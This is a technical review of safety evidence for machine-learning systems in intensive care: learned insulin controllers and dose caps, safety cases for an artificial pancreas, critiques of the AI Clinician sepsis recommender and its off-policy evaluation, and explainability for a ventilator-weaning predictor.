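Trials of learned systems have mostly involved insulin delivered under the skin. In the review by Rodrigues and colleagues, the trial most relevant to hospitals is by Ying and colleagues, whose program recommended insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors approved each dose, so this was not a closed loop. Over five days, patients spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 per cent when senior endocrinologists chose the doses, and low glucose did not increase. Doctors accepted 98.9 per cent of the recommendations, which suggests they were good but provides almost no evidence on whether the doctors would have caught a bad one.

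Rodrigues and colleagues also describe a trial of AIDANET, a closed-loop system in which a small neural network copies the commands of an existing control algorithm. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for a week in everyday life. Testers can compare each of the network's commands with the one the original algorithm would have given, a reference that machine learning systems usually lack, though an accurate copy also repeats the original's mistakes. On past data, 99 per cent of the network's commands were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. If the system issues a command every five minutes, the remaining 1 per cent comes to about three a day, and a safety case would have to show how large those differences can be.

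Reinforcement learning has also been tested in patients, but only on a small scale. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in which the average glucose of 16 patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital once staff start adjusting insulin, so the algorithm may not have caused the improvement.

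For insulin in intensive care, two recent reinforcement learning projects relied on the records of past patients. Researchers cannot see what would have happened if a patient had received the policy's dose, so they have to estimate it. One common technique, fitted Q-evaluation, learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving dose a in state s and following the new policy π from then on. The technique looks for a Q that satisfies this relation at every step in the records:

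Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the record, but the dose π(s′) comes from the new policy. If clinicians rarely gave such a dose in such a state, the estimate is based on little data.

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used this technique to evaluate GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after the operation. Its estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. However, the team chose it from 200 trained models by its score on the same test patients, so some of that lead is probably luck. On patients from other hospitals, the lead shrank to 0.39. That test is more convincing, although the team excluded 4,838 patients because of unclear drug records and kept only 649.

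Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to work out, with hindsight, the best doses for 20 patients. GLUCOSE's doses differed from these by an average of 0.90 units in the first hospital and 1.90 in the others, compared with 1.97 and 2.24 for the treating clinicians' doses. Two intensive care specialists who did not know the source of each regimen rated GLUCOSE's regimens at least as safe as those of senior colleagues. This is decent evidence that the doses are sensible, but no patient received them. Desman and colleagues want to run the system silently alongside current practice and then hold a clinical trial.

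Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, warn that evaluation on records can make a harmful policy look beneficial. They assembled 376,310 decisions about intravenous insulin from 12,209 intensive care patients and kept the irregular times at which staff made them. Many earlier projects sorted events into equal blocks of time, such as four hours, and GLUCOSE uses one-hour blocks. The timing affects the weight given to later rewards. With a discount of 0.95 per decision, a reward one decision away counts the same whether it arrives in 20 minutes or four hours. With 0.999 per minute, it is multiplied by 0.98 after 20 minutes and by 0.79 after four hours. Frost and Harris trained the same algorithms both ways on the same data and obtained policies with different estimated returns. They acknowledge that their own policies also depend on fitted Q-evaluation, and that the records omit things staff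 could see at the bedside.

The reward can also fail to distinguish dangerous outcomes from minor ones. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026) describes a policy for type 1 diabetes that receives a reward of −10 for any glucose reading outside 4.4 to 10 mmol/L. A reading of 4.3, which is nearly normal, therefore receives the same penalty as one of 1.5, which can kill.

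### What a dose cap guarantees

The developers also put a conventional limit around that policy, capping insulin at 5.4 units an hour, the highest rate in the records of the six people they studied. The Cambridge cap was 50 units an hour, about 20 times the median rate that the closed-loop patients received, and it would have let the pump empty a full 50-unit syringe in an hour. A safety case that mentions a cap without giving its value therefore proves very little.

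In the invented intensive-care pump described earlier, a learned component forecasts glucose and a fixed law sets the insulin rate. The rate is 2 units an hour when the forecast is 8 mmol/L, and it rises or falls by 1 unit an hour for each mmol/L above or below that. Separate conventional code keeps the rate between 0 and 6 units an hour and stops the insulin if measured glucose falls below 4 mmol/L. The patient's glucose is steady at 7 mmol/L on 1 unit an hour, and each extra unit an hour lowers it by 0.6 mmol/L an hour.

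| Fault | Forecast (mmol/L) | Rate the law requests (units/hour) | Rate delivered (units/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| The component produces an absurd forecast | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| The forecast is 3 mmol/L too high | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The reading belongs to another patient | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The cap guarantees that the patient never receives more than 6 units in an hour, whatever the learned component produces. An engineer can verify this by reading a line of code and testing the motor, without understanding the neural network. This advantage holds for every patient and every future version of the component.

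However, the cap limits the dose but does not guarantee a safe glucose level. With the absurd forecast, the patient still gets 5 units an hour too many, and glucose falls by 3 mmol/L an hour. The pump stops at 4 mmol/L, but the insulin already given takes glucose down to about 3. When the forecast is 3 mmol/L too high, the cap has no effect. It also does not help a patient who needs insulin but receives none because the forecast is too low.

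The reading from another patient is the most dangerous case in the table, although every part of the pump works correctly. A glucose of 14 is plausible, the forecast is right for the other patient, and 6 units an hour might suit them. The low-glucose stop uses the same reading, so it never acts. After 90 minutes, the true glucose of the patient on the pump is about 2.5 and still falling. Such a mix-up is easy to imagine, because the Cambridge system used blood results typed in by hand for 3.4 per cent of the time after sensor warm-up.

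Other barriers can catch errors that the cap misses. Bagheri and colleagues assumed that glucose can change by at most 2.2 mmol/L in five minutes, so a sudden jump from 7 to 14 mmol/L should make the pump reject the reading. This check fails if the mix-up happens before the infusion starts, because there is no earlier reading to compare. A barcode match between patient and sensor would help in that case, and so would a blood sample soon after the start. The pump could also call the nurse if glucose does not respond to a large change in the dose.

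Lowering the cap makes these overdoses smaller, but it also denies insulin to people who need it. A quarter of the closed-loop patients in Cambridge averaged more than 4.7 units an hour. Setting narrower limits for each patient, as the panel suggested, would avoid this problem. But the pump would then have to take the limit from the patient's record, and a mix-up could supply the wrong limit along with the wrong reading.

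### A safety case for a learned artificial pancreas

Bagheri and colleagues set out a safety case for an artificial pancreas, a closed-loop insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes. Its top claim, that the controller is safe and effective, rests on two others: that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and that the learned predictor is itself safe and effective. This division lets engineers examine a conventional dosing algorithm without having to analyse the inside of the neural network. The diagram of the argument also marks where the context depends on whether the system is for one patient or a whole population, which is useful because insulin affects people so differently.

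The paper develops only the branch about the predictor, using the AMLAS pattern. It assumes that experts have already examined the dosing requirements, but at least one of them is wrong. It requires the controller to give additional insulin while glucose is below its target, which would be dangerous. "Below" is presumably a slip for "above", but nothing in the safety case would catch the error.

All the evidence comes from simulated patients. The team simulated 30 people for 40 days each and discarded 10 because the simulator had produced negative glucose values. The predictor's typical error on test data was 0.17 mmol/L, far below the team's limit of 0.67. But 99.75 per cent of the samples were in the normal range and only 0.11 per cent were low, which amounts to about 250 low readings, or 21 hours of data, across the 20 remaining patients. The typical error is therefore almost no evidence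 of the predictor's accuracy when a patient is in danger, and it does not establish the accurate predictions that the other branch of the argument assumes.

The team then used software that can prove a property of a neural network for every input within a stated range. They tested whether the network followed physiological rules, for example that a large meal raises glucose and that glucose cannot change too quickly. With input ranges taken from the data, the network broke every rule. Bagheri and colleagues conclude that high precision does not show that an algorithm is correct, and this may be the paper's most valuable result.

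They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the rules held. The network passed the rule on the speed of change for starting glucose between 6.1 and 10 mmol/L, a range that excludes low glucose. It passed one version of the meal rule when every glucose input was exactly 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L), but failed when the range widened to 180–183 mg/dL. Critics of safety cases fear this practice of adjusting a requirement until the model passes, although here the researchers reported it openly. A larger network passed some rules that the small one had failed, but failed one that the small one had passed. One of the proofs took 16 days.

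Bagheri and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no argument for the claim that the predictor is safe once it is part of the device. They also never used the network's predictions to set a dose, even for a simulated patient. The paper shows well how to structure a safety argument, but its evidence would not justify connecting the system to a patient.

### What the US regulator asks for

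The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps suggests that manufacturers include a safety case in the application they make before selling a device, as Bagheri and colleagues note. In their reading, the most important requirement in the FDA's 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems is that the system must not make episodes of high or low glucose more frequent or more severe. Showing this requires a comparison with the patient's existing treatment, so a manufacturer needs results from a working closed loop, not just a predictor's average error.

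The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which defines entrance criteria and fallback modes, can help a manufacturer decide what the safety case has to cover. For the invented pump, the entrance criteria could include the barcode match and a blood sample that agrees with the sensor, so the case would need evidence that both checks work on a busy unit. A fallback mode needs its own evidence. When the Cambridge sensor was unavailable, the controller used hourly blood results, and glucose falling at 3 mmol/L an hour can go from 7 to 4 mmol/L between two results. Tests with a reading every minute would not show that the system is safe in that mode.

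## Two safety analyses of a sepsis dosing recommender

Some machine learning systems recommend a dose and leave the decision to a doctor. The best-known example in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London built to recommend fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Safety engineers from the University of York have taken part in two analyses of such systems, and both found that a policy trained to improve survival can still recommend doses that clinicians consider dangerous.

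### How patient records become a dosing policy

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. As Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) describe in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Doctors give fluid into a vein until it brings no further improvement, then start a vasopressor if the pressure is still too low. If fluids alone cannot maintain a patient's blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and more than 40 per cent of such patients die in hospital. Experts still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, so a developer has no agreed dose to use as the right answer in supervised learning. Reinforcement learning needs only a record of what staff gave and what happened to the patient.

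Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They built the policy as follows:

1. Blocks: They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
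2. States: A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients.
3. Actions: They divided fluids into five levels (none, and four ranges of dose) and vasopressors likewise, which gives 25 combinations.
4. Transitions: For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states.
5. Reward: A patient who was alive 90 days after admission earned 100 points, and one who had died earned −100.

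An algorithm then calculated the value of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r + 0.99 × V(s′)]

P is the share of patients who moved to s′, r is the reward, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. Suppose 70 per cent of untreated patients in some state move to a state worth 60 and the rest move to one worth −20. Giving no treatment is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20) = 35.6. If a low dose of vasopressor takes 80 per cent to the better state, the dose is worth 43.6 and the policy recommends it. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the recommendations stop changing.

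Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions that look good by luck. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique that makes a similar point. In very sick patients the usual treatments have consistently poor results, while a rarely used one may have a high but noisy estimated value. Suppose 40 per cent of patients in a state survive whatever the dose. If only six of them received a particular dose, there is about an 18 per cent chance that four or more of the six survived. With eight such rare doses, at least one will probably look much better than the usual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

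### A hazard that no single dose reveals

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues analysed a system closely related to the AI Clinician. It learned from the same database and also chooses among 25 actions, but it estimates their values with a neural network rather than by sorting patients into 750 states. Its reward is 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with further rewards during treatment based on organ failure and on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when organs get too little blood flow.

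The team started from the clinical workflow. A doctor first commits to a dose, then sees the software's recommendation and makes the final decision, which a nurse carries out. Most advisory software shows its recommendation first. Committing first records what the doctor would have done alone, so a trial can measure automation bias. If the doctor writes 0.1, sees 0.8 and settles on 0.6, the recommendation has moved the dose by 0.5. The team planned to drop the first step once the software was trusted. However, committing to a dose first may make a doctor more critical of the recommendation, so the trial's results might not apply to the shorter workflow.

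To find hazards, the team used SHARD, a method for working out what could go wrong with each flow of information. It adapts a technique that chemical engineers use for flows of material through a plant. SHARD's guidewords are omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant applied them to the workflow, leaving out "early" because researchers are still studying whether vasopressors should start sooner.

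This produced a list of six hazards for vasopressors. Staff might give no vasopressor, one the patient does not need, the wrong drug or the wrong dose, or they might give the drug late. The sixth hazard is a sudden change between two consecutive doses, which can happen even when each dose looks acceptable by itself. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause a stroke or a dangerous heart rhythm.

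Jia and colleagues then worked backwards from the bedside and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change:

- Giving the drug (six causes): A kinked line, a pump failure, a disconnected line, a syringe containing only saline, a miscalculated dose or a poor adjustment by the nurse.
- Deciding the dose (three): The doctor does not check the current dose, makes a sharp change independently, or accepts one from the software.
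- Building the model (five): Unsuitable patient features, reward, cost function, settings or training data.
- Supplying its inputs (five): Corrupted data, another patient's details, values in the wrong units, another patient's test results or incorrect test results.

The five causes in the model led to requirements R1 to R5, which support an overall requirement, R0.

| | Requirement | What the team did |
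|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in recommended dose are close to clinicians' practice | Compared dose changes in test patients |
| R1 | The patient features are sufficient to control sudden changes | Added the change from the previous dose as a feature |
| R2 | The reward recognises the desired clinical outcome | Used 90-day survival, organ failure and lactate |
| R3 | The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | Added a penalty for large changes |
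| R4 | The settings are optimised on validation data | Tuned them by hand on 2,149 patients |
| R5 | Recognised criteria define the patient group | Used the international Sepsis-3 definition |

### The redesign and the safety argument

For each of 2,160 test patients, the team found the largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next. They counted a change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min) as hazardous. This is a large change for a single step, since a total dose above 0.5 mcg/kg/min is already high. Clinicians had made such a change in 60 patients (3 per cent), while the original policy would have done so in 756 patients (35 per cent).

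The redesign had two parts. The network received the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and its cost function gained a new term:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Training minimises the cost, so λ sets how strongly the network avoids larger changes. After retraining, 170 patients (8 per cent) had a hazardous change, 77.5 per cent fewer than before.

That is a large improvement, and measuring accuracy would never have led to the test it came from. Jia and colleagues conclude that the new policy meets R0, but its rate is still nearly three times the clinicians'. R0 requires a rate "close to" theirs without defining how close, so no result would clearly have failed it.

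The threshold also misses some large dose changes. The model represents its five vasopressor levels by the doses 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 mcg/kg/min, so only a change between the lowest and highest levels exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which is neither penalized nor counted, though it would affect a patient almost as much as a jump from 0. The retrained policy might therefore have replaced some jumps from 0 to 0.786 with a brief stop at 0.04 before the same high dose. Counting changes at several thresholds would show whether it did.

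The team then assembled the evidence in a safety case. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. The team developed the argument for only one hazard, sudden changes in vasopressor dose, and left the branches for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards undeveloped. The argument relies on six barriers: trained clinicians, the infusion pump, evaluation of the model, its design, the choice of patient data, and an analysis of which variables drive its recommendations. Two linked bow-tie diagrams show how these barriers relate to the hazard's causes.

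Jia and colleagues describe the barriers as diverse, but evaluation, design and data selection all finish before anyone treats a patient. A pump alarm can detect a kinked line but will not sound for a sharp dose change that the doctor has approved. The variable analysis covers all patients together, so it doesn't explain a surprising dose for an individual patient. Clinicians therefore have to stop most of the remaining sharp changes. A few lines of conventional code could compare each recommendation with the current dose and flag every change above 0.75. The code should probably ask for confirmation rather than block the change, because a patient who suddenly collapses may need a large increase.

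### Four decisions that experts called unsafe

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, returned to the AI Clinician itself and applied parts of AMLAS. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia had identified a hazard in the AI Clinician: no hard rule prevented it from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians could not specify the right dose for each patient, but they could describe doses that were wrong at the extremes. The team defined four scenarios:

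| | Patient | Unsafe decision | Data points with such a patient | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level (over 0.65 mcg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
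| D | Pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid level (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy but the best one in the data.

The team then retrained the policy using reward reshaping, which means changing the reward to discourage particular behaviour. They subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that this was the amount needed to change the policy. If survival and death still counted for 100 and −100, the penalty for one unsafe decision equalled the expected loss from a 15-percentage-point rise in the risk of death (0.15 × 200 = 30). That weighting might be reasonable, but the team did not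 base it on evidence about patients.

Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2 per cent. (The four counts in the table add up to more, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians.

The improvement is modest because a penalty only lowers an action's estimated value, so the policy can still choose it if the records suggest that patients who received it tended to survive. The 750 states may also limit what retraining can do. If one state contains patients with blood pressures of 50 and 60, the policy must recommend the same dose for both. A conventional rule that used the patient's actual blood pressure could flag all 18,929 remaining decisions, since the definitions use only recorded measurements. The retraining did not add a hard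 rule, although the lack of such rules is the hazard in York's account.

These counts also come from the training data, so Festor and colleagues graded the retrained policy on the same decisions and definitions used to train it. A better test would use new patients and also check for the hazard from the first analysis, sudden changes in dose. A policy could avoid leaving low blood pressure untreated by jumping from no vasopressor to the highest dose. The retrained AI Clinician mostly recommended more low doses, which is reassuring, but Festor and colleagues do not report how often its dose changed sharply.

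### What clinicians may have known

In more than half of the cases with a pressure below 55 mmHg, clinicians gave no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Unless they made a serious mistake more often than not, many of these decisions had reasons that the definition doesn't cover. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated a low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors may deliberately keep the pressure high after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage.

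The AI Clinician's decisions met the experts' definitions of unsafe less often than doctors' decisions did, but this does not show that the software is safer. Comparing the original and retrained policies is fairer, because neither had access to information outside the record.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment also distort what the software learns. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that reinforcement learning from records assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. For example, if doctors withhold fluid from patients whose lungs sound wet and nobody records the sound, the software may learn that withholding fluid is dangerous, because these patients are sicker and more of them die. It may then recommend fluid for the patients whom fluid would harm.

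Festor and colleagues found that the AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions in every scenario except C, but their statistical test treats data points as independent. A patient who is untreated at one data point is likely to be untreated at the next. Applied to the totals of 21,489 and 20,079, the same formula gives a z-score of about 7, where about 2 is enough for significance. If the data come from about 17,000 patients, with about 58 points each, the correction used for repeated falls in the AMLAS example reduces the z-score to 2.7 when one patient's decisions are slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) and to 1.3 when they are very alike (ρ = 0.5). The formula also doesn't account for clinicians and software facing the same patients, and correcting for that may raise the z-score. Resampling whole patients would deal with both problems.

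### Valuing a policy that nobody has followed

A policy that avoids four kinds of bad decision could still treat patients worse in other ways. Nobody had given patients the AI Clinician's doses, so both Imperial papers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from records of treatment under another. Festor and colleagues report a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. In the 2018 paper, the values were 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians, based on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

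The 2018 figures come from weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. For each patient, the researcher takes every block in turn and divides the new policy's probability of giving the recorded dose by the clinicians' probability of giving it. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's weight w. The estimated value of the policy is then:

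V = sum of (w × outcome) ÷ sum of w

A policy that always gives the same dose in a given state assigns zero probability to every other dose, so one mismatch would remove a patient from the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues softened this by giving the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and splitting the remaining 0.01 among the other 24, or about 0.0004 each.

Two hypothetical patients have two blocks each, and their clinicians gave every recorded dose with a probability of 0.5. The first patient received the recommended dose both times and survived, which gives a weight of (0.99 ÷ 0.5)² = 3.92. The second received it only once and died, which gives a weight of 0.0017. Half the patients died, but the estimated value is 99.9 out of 100. The second patient might have died because the clinicians ignored good advice, or might have died anyway, but the death barely affects the estimate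 in either case.

Real records have many more blocks to match. Clinicians gave roughly the recommended amount of fluid 36 per cent of the time, and a full match requires the vasopressor dose to agree as well. If matches were independent, fewer than one patient in a million would have matching fluid doses for 14 blocks in a row. In practice, matches cluster in patients whose condition and treatment hardly change. The estimate therefore depends heavily on these patients, although doctors most need advice about others.

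The reported values suggest that this happened. At a discount of 0.99 per block, a survivor with 72 hours of records, or 18 blocks, contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. In the other hospitals, 16.4 per cent of patients died, so clinicians should score about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 57, which agrees with their reported 56.9. By the same calculation, the AI Clinician's 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Shorter records would increase each survivor's contribution, so the score could include some deaths. But it is much more likely that the estimate was based mainly on survivors than that the AI Clinician would prevent almost all deaths from sepsis. The value of 99.5 in the second analysis is even harder to believe, if the reward still ran from −100 to 100.

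This weakness can give a poor policy a misleadingly high score. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat them, so these patients' records, which include most of the deaths, would receive almost no weight. The paper omits off-policy evaluation for this reason.

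### The critics and the reply

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found a warning of this kind in the original results. Komorowski and colleagues had built 500 candidate models and compared the AI policy with other options, including giving no drugs to anyone, which scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the models. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation ignores hard cases, so software can improve its score by acting differently from the clinicians in those cases.

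Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score effectively comes only from the healthiest patients, so it is not comparable with the others. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give, so its score could not have come from recommending nothing. This answers the criticism that the software had learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the evaluation is reliable, because a method that ranks no treatment above real care may also overrate a policy that recommends too much.

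The critics' experiment was weaker than their argument. They built a different model, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their main illustration was one patient for whom this model recommended neither treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one patient and a different model provide little evidence about the AI Clinician. They added that clinicians had left this patient's blood pressure at 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggests an unrecorded reason for doing so.

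The two sides also disagreed about the use of four-hour blocks. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's pressure can fall and recover within one block. The block may then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the software could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. The critics also wanted the reward to include points for keeping blood pressure normal, while the developers replied that treatments which improve such measurements have sometimes reduced survival. Both concerns are reasonable. Festor and colleagues, who included Komorowski, later moved partly towards the critics' position by adding penalties. All four of their scenarios penalise either leaving low pressure untreated or giving the highest dose when pressure is already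 adequate or high.

The 2018 paper also claimed that patients whose doses matched the recommendations had the lowest death rate. This might reflect good advice, but it could also arise because the sickest patients receive unusual doses and are more likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their original graph. It averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less appeared to match perfectly.

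Their most useful answer was that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and that it needed testing in live use.

### Newer policies and tests on the ward

Researchers have built many successors to the AI Clinician on the same kind of records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that AI Clinician II outperformed both clinicians and the first version under three methods of off-policy evaluation. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but none of the methods can account for clinicians' reasons for treatment that were never recorded. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) described a version of the AI Clinician rebuilt on newer data and noted that reliable benchmarks for such models "remain elusive".

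Other researchers have changed the decision that the model learns or the reward it is trained on. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a model that learns when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, if noradrenaline is not enough. A decision to start one drug is narrower than a choice among 25 combinations, so it should be easier to test in a trial. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives the reward from clinicians' notes, because measurements often miss things like the response to treatment. The notes could supply some of the missing reasons, if clinicians wrote them down.

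In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) show why an average value is not enough. Their model finds similar past patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatments has the lowest estimated risk of death. On 6,928 new patients, its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points above the clinicians'. For patients with several abnormal organ systems, it was 2.98 points below. The second figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval −6.24 to 1.38), but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. Sicker patients in general did not show the same drop, so the problem seems to be conflicting signs more than severity. The team also tested the advice on 228 physicians, a step that the two York analyses left for later studies.

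Imperial has also moved towards live testing. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, a first study ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", in which off-duty clinicians reviewed its recommendations on batches of patient data and nobody used them to treat patients. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units to confirm that the software runs reliably. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives the study's planned size as 15 participants. Even if all 15 were patients and the software made no dangerous recommendation for any of them, it might still make one for up to 18 per cent of patients overall.

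The next study, XP2, was to run the software in real time at the bedside in four units from February to June 2023, with 64 participants, including both patients and senior doctors. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and shows no update since the planned start date.

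## Explanations as safety evidence: a ventilator-weaning predictor

The analyses of the sepsis recommenders judged each policy by counting the doses it would have given. Another approach is to work out which patient measurements led a model to its answer. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) used such explanations as evidence in a safety case. Their example was a neural network that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator.

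### When to take the tube out

*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 40 per cent of intensive care patients need a ventilator that pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Weaning means reducing this support until staff can remove the tube (extubation). The last step is often a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help for at least 30 minutes.

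Leaving the breathing tube in too long raises the patient's risk of pneumonia, airway injury, delirium and death. Removing it too early can also be fatal. Up to a quarter of patients need the tube put back within two or three days, sometimes urgently, and then stay longer in intensive care. Hospitals use different weaning protocols, and experts have not agreed on a standard one.

The network takes 25 inputs each hour, including ventilator settings, vital signs and blood results, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue for the next hour. Jia, Kaul and colleagues started with 8,860 admissions to a Boston hospital. They removed patients who died, had missing or erroneous data, or spent less than eight hours on the ventilator. They also removed 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning that the tube was put back within 48 hours. This left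 2,299 admissions, 231 of them for testing. The network was right 86 per cent of the time, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 in the 2021 paper and 0.923 in the 2022 paper.

These figures provide little evidence about premature extubation, because the test set contained none of the patients whose extubation had failed. The network also learned from the times when staff removed the tube, so if they tended to do so half a day late, its predictions could be half a day late and still score well. The safety requirement that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely" sets no limit on how early or late a prediction may be.

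### One patient, explained twice

Feature importance gives each input a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. The team used a method called DeepLIFT, which compares the patient with a reference case. For input i, with value xᵢ for the patient and x′ᵢ for the reference, the score is:

importanceᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × mᵢ

Here mᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to that input between the two cases. The scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs. The network gave a 78-year-old woman 0.93 and the reference 0.13, so her scores should add up to 0.80. Her positive scores far outweighed her negative ones, so the network predicted that she should stay on the ventilator.

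The reference is an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every input. The model's output for this patient is 0.13, which classifies the patient as ready for extubation despite the lowest blood pressure and oxygen saturation in the data. The mistake may be harmless in itself because no real patient has these values, but every importance score is a comparison with this imaginary patient.

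The choice of reference also hides that the woman's record shows no spontaneous breaths, which a doctor would consider important. The reference value for this input is also zero, so the formula gives it a score of zero whatever mᵢ is. Jia and colleagues noticed the zero score and warned that the input might matter in other cases, but it may well matter in hers too.

A counterfactual explanation instead looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would flip the prediction. Given a patient x, a model f and a measure of distance d, it searches for a case c that solves:

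minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) < 0.5

The team used a program called DiCE, which produces several different answers and can hold fixed any inputs that nobody can change, such as age. It gave three for the same woman in the 2022 paper (a dash means no change):

| Input | Patient | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
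| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Pressure kept in the lungs between breaths | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oxygen in the air supplied | 100% | – | 40% | – |
| Spontaneous breaths per minute | 0 | – | 24 | – |
| Sedation score (0 is alert and calm) | −1 | – | 0 | – |
| Heart rate | 119 | – | 110 | – |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 | – | 10 | – |
| All breaths per minute | 24 | 26 | – | – |
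| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 124 | 108 | 118 | – |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 98 | – | – | 96 |
| Volume of each breath (ml) | 541 | – | – | 560 |
| Prediction | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

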